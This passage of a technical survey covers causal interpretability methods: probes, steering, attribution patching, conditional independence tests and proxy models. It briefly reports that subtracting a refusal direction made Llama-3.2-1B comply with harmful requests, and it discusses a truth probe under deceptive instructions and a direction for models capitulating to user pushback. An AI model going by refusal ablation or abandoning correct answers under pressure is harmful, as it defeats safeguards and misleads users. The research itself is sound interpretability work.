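The lens score carried over between models. Scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted the effect of steering with a correlation of 0.88 in Llama-8B and 0.85 in Qwen-7B, and correlations across all pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. This could help someone who can't look inside the second model, but all the models tested were open, and the correlations measure only the order of the concepts, not the size of the effects. Some of the agreement may come from facts that are easy for every model. The lens score was between 0.47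 and 0.95, depending on the family, on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on the others. Chlenski and colleagues also found, with attention patterns, that similarity between models is not enough.

### A truth probe whose best-aligned features do little

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, obtained a much less encouraging result with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". The probe was a single direction w at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. To see what the probe was reading, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

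w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, |w · dᵢ|, and again by the gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with fᵢ. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.10, and their top 16 features had only two in common. That is still far more than chance would produce, but a small minority. Because a gradient is itself only an estimate of what an intervention would do, the better evidence comes from removing the features and counting how often the answer changed:

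| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by match with the probe and activation together | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features that best match the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the highest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers in a parallel experiment, so the probe had found something relevant. But the features whose directions best matched the probe accounted for only about a third of that effect. The size of the edit doesn't explain this gap, because these features made up 13.9% of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings.

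A feature's match with the probe doesn't reflect how active the feature is on the prompts in question or whether later layers respond to it. Including either factor helped. Tiwari and colleagues chose the most effective set of features using only the probe, the autoencoder and recorded activations, without information about the model's output, which makes this set especially interesting for people who can't intervene.

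Even a real effect can be easy to misinterpret. Removing the features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy under the deceptive instruction fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model more honest. They seem to push it towards saying "True".

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

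A decomposition by Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, helps to explain how the lens can predict steering so well when the geometry of a probe predicts so little. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next word, and let r be a list with a 1 for every word that expresses a concept and a 0 for every other word. The probability that the model expresses the concept is then q = Σ pᵥrᵥ. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the word scores by approximately s = Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. The model turns scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which responds only to differences between scores. To first order, the change in q is

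Δq ≈ Σ pᵥ (rᵥ − q)(sᵥ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of s weighted by p. This is the covariance of r and s, and a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

Δq ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the edit changes the word scores overall. Responsiveness depends on q, the probability the model already gives the concept's words. Because r contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.01 when q is 0.0001. With capacity and alignment unchanged, the edit then has a fiftieth of the effect. Alignment measures whether the scores that rise belong to the concept's words. Unlike the match between a feature and a probe, it depends on the model's output.

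The test covered 50 concepts in four models, using 16,000 passages of web text, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could make the model less likely to express it. The factors also depended strongly on the passage. On average, the best direction for promoting a concept in one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

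A high lens score goes with favourable values of all three factors. The target word is usually a plausible continuation, the steering direction tends to point towards it, and at a late layer there is little computation left to cancel the change. Responsiveness probably varies much more in a mixed set of concepts, which may be why the correlation there was so low. The match between a feature and a probe measures none of the three factors. The two studies also addressed different questions. Billa compared the effects of adding directions for different concepts, while the truth study by Tiwari and colleagues compared the effects of removing different features of one concept.

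The decomposition suggests a way to improve probes. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently use directions that predict the concept but barely affect the rest of the network. Finding the better directions requires access to the weights, to calculate J, but no intervention.

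### Probe accuracy and the size of the effect

Some accurate probes find directions with no effect, but higher accuracy might still make an effect more likely. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied what happens when a user objects to a correct answer. In each of eight models, they compared activations from conversations where the model switched to a wrong answer with those from conversations about the same question where it held firm. The average difference gave a direction for giving in, or capitulation. Before collecting data, they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 on questions not used to fit the direction. Only the three models with more than 3 billion weights reached it.

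They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models and measured how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters causally. The data support this only weakly. The estimated effects do not rise steadily with AUROC, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap heavily. Their effects differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the estimates are independent. The effects for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ more clearly, by about 2.5 standard errors, but these models differ in much more than the quality of their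 probes.

The study better supports the more modest claim that a direction can predict behavior significantly better than chance even if removing it has no detectable effect. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted capitulation better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, and a researcher could reasonably have reported it as a discovery, yet removing it had no detectable effect. Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-14B would test the stronger claim. That direction had an AUROC of 0.720, just above the minimum, and Aamir and Bin Adil predict that removing it would do nothing, but they have not run the experiment.

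### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

Researchers with the weights can also use derivatives to estimate the effect of an intervention directly. The intervention here is usually activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, as in the example of the network that adds three numbers. Let a be a component's original activation, a′ its replacement, and M some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. With δ = a′ − a, the effect is

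Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

To avoid a separate run for every component, one can expand M around a:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the rates at which M changes with each entry of a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates themselves change. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient. A single backward pass, which training also uses, gives the gradients for all components at once. Removing an autoencoder feature changes its activation by −fᵢ. The gradient ranking that did badly in the truth study left out this factor.

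The estimate fails when M is far from a straight line between a and a′. Suppose M is a probability, M(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and patching lowers a from 6 to 0. The probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. At a = 6 the curve is saturated (almost flat), with a gradient of 0.00247. The estimate is therefore 0.00247 × (−6) ≈ −0.015, about 34 times too small, and a researcher who relied on it would dismiss an important component. If patching instead raises a from 0 to 6, the estimate is too large. The gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is +1.5, which is three times the true change and more than any probability can change.

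Attention saturates in a similar way when a model puts almost all of it on one word. *AtP* (2024) identified this as one of two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The other is that large positive and negative effects cancel. Its method recalculates the attention exactly before using gradients for the remaining steps, and randomly drops parts of the backward pass to reduce this cancellation.

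*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that, across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of measured effects. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

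Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding the term ½ δᵀHδ, which takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. In the example above, the added term changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, still far from −0.4975. Splitting the change into six equal steps, with a new gradient and second derivative at each, gives −0.492. In Llama-3.1-8B, correction in five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task of working out which of two named people received something. On a test of factual knowledge, it cut the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

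They also propose a warning score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|), which is the size of the first omitted term relative to the estimate. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half had scores above 0.3, but only 36% of the estimates with scores above 0.3 were off by that much. The score can also miss a bad estimate, as the worked example shows. For the patch from 6 to 0, the score is about 3, a clear warning. For the patch from 0 to 6, the estimate is three times too large, but the score is exactly 0 because the second derivative is zero at the starting point.

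A proxy measurement can predict the effects of interventions accurately in one model but not in another of the same general kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one model, the estimates from attribution patching tracked the effects measured by activation patching. In the other, π₀.₅, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant. For changes to words about direction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

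### Calibrating the estimates with a few interventions

When researchers can run only some interventions, they can use the results to correct their estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. They patched a representative sample of components, calculated the median error, and shifted all the remaining estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates.

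The choice of components used to calculate the shift made a big difference. Using those with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings compared with making no shift. Components with large estimates tend to have unusual errors, so a correction that suits them does not suit the rest.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so Zhang and colleagues could learn each component's typical error on some prompts and use it to correct the estimate of its average effect on others, with no further interventions. This cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion, but raised it by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B on the task about named people. Selection is again the likely reason for the increase, because they had measured components mostly on prompts where the estimates were large.

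A passive measurement calibrated against the results of interventions may be unreliable where intervention is impossible. Researchers can mostly test only small open models and easily located features, which are not a random sample of the cases they care about. A calibration that is accurate on the tested cases can still make estimates for the others worse.

### When the intervention itself misleads

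All these comparisons treat the result of the intervention as the truth, but it is only certain to be true of the edited network. An edit can push activations outside the range they take on ordinary inputs, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. In one of Billa's demonstrations, subtracting a refusal direction made Llama-3.2-1B comply with harmful requests, but at higher strengths the model repeated itself. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Substantial shifts towards other words appeared only with stronger edits that made the text less fluent. An experimenter who raises the strength until a concept appears may therefore be measuring damage to the model.

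An intervention can also miss a real cause. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, asked whether the answer that a probe finds during a model's written reasoning is already fixed. They first checked whether steering Qwen3.5-4B at the point where it writes its answer could change that answer. Steering failed to change it in all 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from their steering experiments. Without this check, they might have reported that the direction they steered along had no causal role.

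They had more success with activations that the model had produced itself. Just before the model named one candidate answer, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from just before it named another. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random point in the same reasoning. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit. These results fit Han and colleagues' earlier finding that probes at the same layer decoded the next name with 91% accuracy but the final answer with only 21%, close to chance. The experiment was exploratory, however, and the agreement is partly to be expected, because the activations just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write it.

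Technical details can affect results as much as the choice of edit. Aamir and Bin Adil found that using less precise arithmetic changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten, a larger change than the effect they were trying to measure. With the software they needed for removing directions, Llama-3.1-8B also fell into repetition in 13% of conversations even when no direction was removed, compared with under 1% in their standard software. This affected both sides of the comparison equally, but the null result for Llama still comes from a model that was not behaving normally.

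Patching can mislead even when it has exactly the predicted effect. Consider a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores x along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. A probe along this direction is perfectly accurate, because h₁ + h₂ equals x. To test the hypothesis by patching, the researcher runs the network on x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and changes h₁ + h₂ to 3, its value when x = 3. Moving along (1, 1, 0) adds the same amount to both units, so the activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the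 network normally uses neither of the first two units to compute its output.

When a patched direction combines two units, the first can supply the information while the second, normally inactive, supplies the effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes this possibility and reports examples in language models, both on a task about named people and in factual recall. This is a serious problem for calibration because the probe and the intervention agree but both point to the wrong units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda do not reject patching altogether. On the task about named people, where earlier researchers had already traced much of the mechanism, they also found a direction for which patching gave a faithful account.

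In a published reply objecting to this work, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition of an illusion. They argued that the examples in language models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a network to store a feature along a direction. The direction (1, 1, 0) qualifies if changing the activations along it only has to change the output in the right way, but not if the network must also use the direction on ordinary inputs. Passive measurements show that the network doesn't use it on those inputs, because the second unit is always 0 and the activations (2, 1, 1) never occur without an edit.

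## Testing whether a network uses a feature that cannot be edited

Dermatologists consider the symmetry of a skin lesion when they judge whether it is melanoma, a skin cancer. A researcher can't test whether an image classifier also relies on symmetry by changing the symmetry alone, because making a symmetrical lesion asymmetrical means repainting much of it, which also changes its area, border or colour. There are many ways to repaint it, each with different side effects. Patching and steering don't help either if nobody knows which units compute symmetry.

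Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020) proposed a test for this situation in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*. For each image, the test requires the value of the feature X, the network's prediction P, and the ground-truth label GT. It does not require access to the network's internals.

### Ruling out the other explanations

The test relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, under which every statistical dependence arises from one of the three causal graphs described earlier. The test is meant to rule out all of them except X → P.

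To find the possible common causes, Reimers and colleagues draw a causal graph of training and prediction together. The true label determines what images of a class tend to look like, so it affects both the training set TS and the features of any new image. Training turns TS into the weights W, and the network computes P from W and some features of the image. If X̄ stands for all the features that are independent of X once we know the label, the graph contains these arrows:

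GT → TS → W → P

GT → X̄ → P

GT → X

The open question is whether there is also an arrow X → P. An arrow from P to X is impossible, because the image exists before the prediction. The only common cause in the graph is the label. Melanomas are more often asymmetrical than harmless lesions and also tend to get higher melanoma scores, so asymmetry and score would correlate even if the network used only colour. Among images with the same label, this correlation disappears. So if

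p(P | X, GT) ≠ p(P | GT)

the only remaining explanation is that X causes P, and Reimers and colleagues then call X relevant. They never have to measure X̄ or even list what it contains.

The researchers first tried the test on a network whose workings they could check. The network had to distinguish boxes from crosses in noisy images. Seven patterns of 2 × 3 pixels occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough for the task. The network had a single 2 × 3 filter, so it could detect only one pattern, which the researchers could identify from its weights. All seven patterns predicted the output almost perfectly, with r² (the share of variation explained) between 0.978 and 1.000. With the label held constant, the pattern that matched the filter still predicted the output (p rounds to 0.000), while the other six did not predict it significantly (p from 0.384 to 0.980).

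The noise distinguished the right pattern from the others, because a box whose pixels happened to be slightly lighter where the filter responds got a slightly higher score. The noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so almost nothing except the label connected one pattern with another, which is rarely true of real images.

The test also needs some variation in the network's output among images with the same label. *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2019) applies an earlier version of the method to an "oracle" that reports the correct answer without using the input. The test correctly indicated that the oracle used neither of two candidate features. But a network that worked out the answer perfectly from the input would produce the same data. Its output would not vary among images with the same label, so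 the test would indicate that it used no features.

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

The 2020 study applied the test to two published classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, which detect 80 object types in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the number of object types for which each feature was relevant at a significance level of 0.001.

| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
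|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half of the image | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half of the image | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

The low numbers for left and right make sense, at least for ML-GCN, because its training included randomly mirrored images. Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN on this evidence because an ideal detector would ignore position. The seven object types for which area seemed irrelevant to ML-GCN included toasters and hairdryers. The researchers suggest the network may recognise these from their surroundings. But each appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267, so the test may have had too little data.

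The same doubt applies to Reimers and colleagues' experiment with birds, in which a classifier had to distinguish white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. The two species differ in their throat markings and in the yellow patches near their eyes. The test detected no dependence on the area or colour of either feature, with p-values from 0.330 to 0.446. Reimers and colleagues concluded that the classifier did not use these features, but a null result from only 120 images is weak evidence for that.

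A test of a prize-winning skin-lesion classifier found that symmetry was relevant to its score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not to its score for melanoma (p = 0.632). This is strange because symmetry is part of the rule dermatologists use to recognise melanoma.

A year later, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) reported the opposite result in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. They trained new classifiers following the same published design, along with a second design, and tested them on about 10,000 images. They ran three statistical tests and counted a feature as used if at least two gave p-values below 0.01. By this standard, all nine melanoma classifiers of the original design used asymmetry, and none of the six keratosis classifiers did. The nine are variants built on three kinds of network, so they are not nine independent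 confirmations. Still, the later result is based on more data and makes more medical sense. The earlier finding for keratosis would not have met the stricter threshold.

The 2021 study also tested features that the classifiers should ignore. Of the 23 classifier outputs, 22 depended on the area of coloured patches stuck next to the lesion, 20 on the patient's age, 14 on skin colour and 4 on sex. The patches come from a study of moles in children, and every image with a patch shows a harmless lesion, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

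### Features that vary together within a class

The argument's weak point is its claim that the label is the only common cause. Suppose that half of all melanomas are advanced. Of the advanced ones, 80% are large and 80% are asymmetrical. Of the early ones, 20% are large and 20% are asymmetrical. Within each stage, size and symmetry are independent. A network that responds only to size gives large melanomas high scores, and 68% of large melanomas are asymmetrical, compared with 32% of small ones. Disease stage is a second common cause that is missing from the graph, and it makes asymmetry and score dependent even though every lesion has the same label. Asymmetry therefore passes the test although the network ignores it.

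The graph leaves out such cases by definition, since X̄ contains only features that are independent of X given the label, which size is not. A positive result supports only the claim that the network uses X or something that varies with X within a class.

The 2021 study seems to contain a real example. As a check, Reimers and colleagues tested four features that should carry little or no useful information, such as the angle of the lesion in the image and the image's position in the online archive. Two of three tests flagged 3 of the 92 combinations of feature and classifier output, although the paper's text counts only 2. This rate is reassuringly low, but two of the three flagged combinations involved archive position, which no network can read from an image. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the network probably responded to something else that differs between sources,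 such as the camera or the patients.

This also makes the result for coloured patches less certain. Images with patches show children's moles, and children's skin may differ from adults' in ways that affect the score. In the photographs, objects near the bottom of the frame are often closer to the camera and therefore look larger, so a detector that responds only to size could appear to use vertical position.

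In the extreme case, two features contain exactly the same information. If the network's output depends on X, it also depends on exp(X), because each can be calculated from the other. Reimers and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish between such features, and argue that no method should, since a network that computes f(X³) uses X as much as it uses X³. This is reasonable if the question is what information affects the output, but it limits the method for anyone who wants to know which quantity the network computes along the way. A feature will also pass the test if it merely carries information about a relevant one, as the length of a lesion's border does about its area.

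If a researcher suspects a common cause and can measure it, they can hold it constant too, for example by comparing melanomas of equal size. Unmeasured common causes require other methods.

Another remedy is to look for a similar case where an edit is possible. Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024), in *Facing Asymmetry*, did this for 17 networks that classify facial expressions. They first ran the observational test on images of 36 healthy people and 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face. The score for "happy" depended on symmetry in 33 of 34 tests. But the patients and the healthy volunteers sat in front of different camera systems, so the camera could be a common cause in the half of the tests that compared the two groups.

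They then generated 200 artificial faces with a three-dimensional model and reduced the movement of the left half in ten steps, keeping identity, lighting and pose unchanged. On average, lower symmetry reduced the scores for all six emotions in all 17 networks, by up to 3.7 percentage points per step. This agrees with the observational result, but because every network tested positive both times, we can't estimate from it how often the observational test gives a false positive.

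Making a face smile on only one side reduces its symmetry, but it also weakens the smile, which could cause part of the drop. Comparing these faces with symmetrical ones that have a half-strength smile on both sides would help to separate the two effects.

### The statistics of conditional independence

Even if the causal graph is right, the statistical test used to draw the conclusion can give a wrong result. Reimers and colleagues used three tests in 2021. Partial correlation subtracts the class average from both the feature and the prediction and correlates what is left, so it detects only linear relationships. The fast conditional independence test (FCIT) checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares similarities between pairs of examples and can detect non-linear relationships, but its result depends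 on how the user defines similarity.

The three tests often disagreed. For the number of distinct structures visible in a lesion, such as streaks or globules, HSIC found a dependence in 20 of 23 cases, partial correlation in 4 and FCIT in none. Reimers and colleagues suggest that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any diagnosis, an effect that a linear test would miss. If so, a majority vote would usually reject a correct finding.

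*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that if a conditional independence test keeps false alarms below a set rate for every possible distribution, it can't detect any dependence more often than that rate. For example, a test that gives false alarms at most 5% of the time would also detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time. Useful tests therefore have to assume something about the data.

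This limit matters less for the original method, because its label takes only two values. A researcher can run an ordinary independence test within each class, and the proof doesn't cover such tests. The limit matters much more once the researcher also holds continuous quantities such as area or age constant to address confounding. Hardly any two images then match exactly, so the test has to estimate how X and P vary with those quantities. He and colleagues find that errors in these estimates are a main source of false alarms in a widely used family of tests. They also find that tuning the test to detect more dependences tends to produce more false alarms.

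The conditional randomisation test assumes that we know how X is distributed given the other features. It draws B artificial values of X for each example from this distribution, creating B artificial data sets in which X is linked to the outcome only through the other features. It then measures the dependence between X and the outcome in the real data and in each artificial data set. If k of the artificial data sets show a dependence at least as strong as the real data, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B).

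Recent work applies this idea to modern models. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) combines the test with TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, and obtains valid p-values without retraining the model. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) replaces a feature in a trained model's input with artificial values and measures how much worse the predictions become.

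Both methods depend on separate input features. The symmetry of a lesion is not a separate input, so giving the network an image with an artificial value of symmetry would require the same edit that was impossible in the first place. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, also point out that the required distributions are hard to estimate for images and text. Their own method avoids them by masking part of the input, training a second network on the masked data and comparing the two networks' errors. This shows whether the masked part helps to predict the outcome, but not whether a particular trained network uses it.

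### Adjusting for a conversation's topic

The same problem arises inside the network when researchers look for the units that cause a behaviour. Political prompts may activate certain units and also lead to more toxic replies. Those units will then seem to cause toxicity even if they respond only to politics. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by giving prompts different weights.

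For example, a unit might be active on 80 of 100 prompts about politics and 20 of 100 about cooking, while 10% of replies about politics and 2% of those about cooking are toxic, whether or not the unit is active. Of the 100 prompts that activate the unit, 8.4% get toxic replies, compared with 3.6% of the others. Correcting for topic means weighting each prompt by the overall share of prompts with its activation state (here 0.5) divided by the share within its topic. A political prompt that activates the unit gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a cooking prompt that does gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both topics then count equally among prompts that activate the unit and among those that don't, so the toxicity rate is 6% in both groups and the false effect disappears.

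Fotouhi and colleagues use a more elaborate version to estimate an indirect effect, the part of a prompt's effect on toxicity that passes through a given block of the network. They applied it to two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, which completed prompts from a set designed to elicit toxic text. GPT-4 classified 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. After they adjusted for topic, the blocks' estimated contributions to toxicity were more even, especially in Bloomz.

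The adjustment was coarse because an algorithm sorted the prompts into just three topics, whose toxicity rates ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini. The graph also has an arrow directly from topic to toxicity, although a language model gets the topic only through the prompt. The arrow makes sense only because the analysis replaces each prompt with a short numerical summary, which may leave out part of the topic.

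Weighting is also difficult because networks are deterministic, and it needs the same activations to occur with different prompts. Fotouhi and colleagues therefore compress prompts and activations to 25 numbers each, so that different prompts look more alike. This makes the calculation possible, but the variation it relies on comes partly from the information they discarded. The decisive check, which they left for later, would be to switch off the blocks identified with and without the adjustment and compare how much toxicity falls in each case.

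### Learning from approximate counterfactual texts

With text, a researcher can at least try to edit the feature. To learn how a restaurant's service affects a network's rating of a review, a researcher would ideally have the review that the same customer would have written on the same evening if the service had been bad. Nobody can observe that review, but a person can write something close to it. CEBaB, a data set for testing explanations, contains 2,299 real restaurant reviews and edited versions of them, 15,089 texts in all. For each edit, a paid worker tried to change the verdict on food, service, noise or ambiance and leave everything else alone.

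Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use such pairs to train a second network that predicts how the original would respond to a change. Let N be the original network, M the proxy model, x a review, x′ its edited version and t a marker that describes the edit, such as "service becomes negative". Training reduces two errors at once:

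L₁ = CE(N(x), M(x))

L₂ = CE(N(x′), M(x; t))

The cross-entropy CE is small when two sets of output probabilities agree. Minimizing L₁ trains the proxy to imitate the original network on ordinary reviews, and minimizing L₂ trains it to predict the original network's output for an edited review from the unedited review and the marker. For a new review, M(x; t) − N(x) then estimates the effect of the change without requiring an edited version.

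In a second design, the researchers replace the marker with a group of the proxy's hidden units reserved for each concept. To represent a change to bad service, they replace the service units' values with their values on another review that complains about the service, and train the proxy to match the original network's output on the edited text. The proxy therefore has to carry all the information it uses about service in those units.

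Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with the measured change N(x′) − N(x) on test reviews. For a classifier based on BERT, the average distance between the two was 0.45 with either design and 0.74 with the best earlier method, where 0 is perfect. Adding the edited reviews to the training data of an earlier method barely helped (0.73), so the gain came from how the proxies used the pairs.

Human edits are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with a different real review that had the same verdicts on everything except the target concept. With these pairs, the marker design gave a distance of 0.63 for the BERT classifier, which is worse than with human edits but better than earlier methods.

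### What imitation leaves open

A proxy that predicts the original's outputs perfectly may still compute them differently. In the three-unit network described earlier, removing the first two units would not change any output. Wu and colleagues start each proxy from a copy of the original's weights, which makes some similarity likely but also means that this version of the method won't work for closed models. Further training then changes the copy, and in the second design Wu and colleagues use this training to create groups of units that each stand for a single concept.

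An example from Wu and colleagues shows that the original need not have such groups of units. They took a review that complained about loud music but praised the food and the waiters, and calculated how much each word contributed to a positive rating through the units reserved for noise. In the proxy, the total contribution was −0.98, and "loud" had the strongest negative effect. In the original, the total through the same units was +0.04, and no such pattern appeared. The proxy is therefore evidence about how the original responds to changes in the text, but the location of a concept inside the proxy results from the proxy's training. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original, since it rates reviews about as well, which would avoid the problem but leave the question about the original unanswered.

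The scores are also in some doubt because their reference was itself a set of human edits. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which the counterfactual texts follow from a known causal model. The causal model sets concepts such as a job applicant's gender, education and experience, using equations with random noise. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from these values, a template and a short description of the writer. The researchers create the counterfactual by changing one concept, recalculating everything that depends on it, and having GPT-4o write the text again with the same noise, template and description.

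Earlier researchers had found that, on restaurant reviews, asking a language model to write the edited text predicted effects better than matching, which uses the most similar existing text with the desired value of the concept. In the new test, written edits did worse, with an average error of 0.55 across five classifiers and three data sets, compared with 0.34 for the best form of matching. Written edits put the effects of two changes in the right order 49% of the time, about as often as guessing, compared with 74% for matching.

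Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, which helps only when human edits are the reference. They did not test Causal Proxy Models, but the same concern applies to the proxies' best scores, which came from proxies trained on human edits and tested on other human edits. However, the new test may favour matching, because the candidate texts come from the same artificial process as the correct answers.

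The two tests also estimate different effects. In the restaurant test, the workers tried to change one concept and keep everything else fixed. In the artificial job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and experience, because gender affects both in the causal model. A classifier that ignores every mention of gender could therefore still give a different score, and whether that counts as an effect of gender depends on the researcher's question.

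## Hidden common causes: correcting for them with proxies and bounding their effect

Fotouhi and colleagues could correct for the topic of a conversation because they had assigned a topic to every prompt. Often the common cause has no such label, and a researcher has only measurements that correlate with it. An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows how much such measurements can help.

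Suppose half the questions that people put to a language model are about medicine (T = 1) and half are not (T = 0), and nobody has recorded which. A feature F inside the model is on (1) or off (0), and the reply contains a warning (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). F and Y each match T in 90% of cases. F has no effect on Y, so once we know the topic, F tells us nothing more about the reply. When the feature is on, 90% of the questions are medical, and the share of replies with a warning is

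0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When the feature is off, the share is 0.18. The topic causes the whole difference of 0.64, but nobody could discover this from F and Y alone.

### Adjusting for a noisy label

Suppose users tag their own questions, the model never sees the tags, and a tag W matches the true topic 80% of the time. We can try to adjust for topic by comparing questions that have the same tag. Among questions tagged as medical, 97% are really medical when the feature is on, compared with 31% when it is off. The warning rates are therefore 0.88 and 0.35, a difference of 0.53. The difference is the same among the other questions, so adjusting for the tag removes only about a sixth of the false effect.

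*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) reviews earlier work on this kind of adjustment. If the hidden cause has two values, adjusting for one proxy generally reduces the bias without removing it. If it has more than two, even this reduction requires further assumptions.

A researcher who knows how often the tag is wrong can do better. Let a be the share of all questions that are medical, turn the feature on and get a warning, and let b be the share that are not medical but do the same. The tag mixes the two in known proportions:

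0.8a + 0.2b = 0.325

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.085

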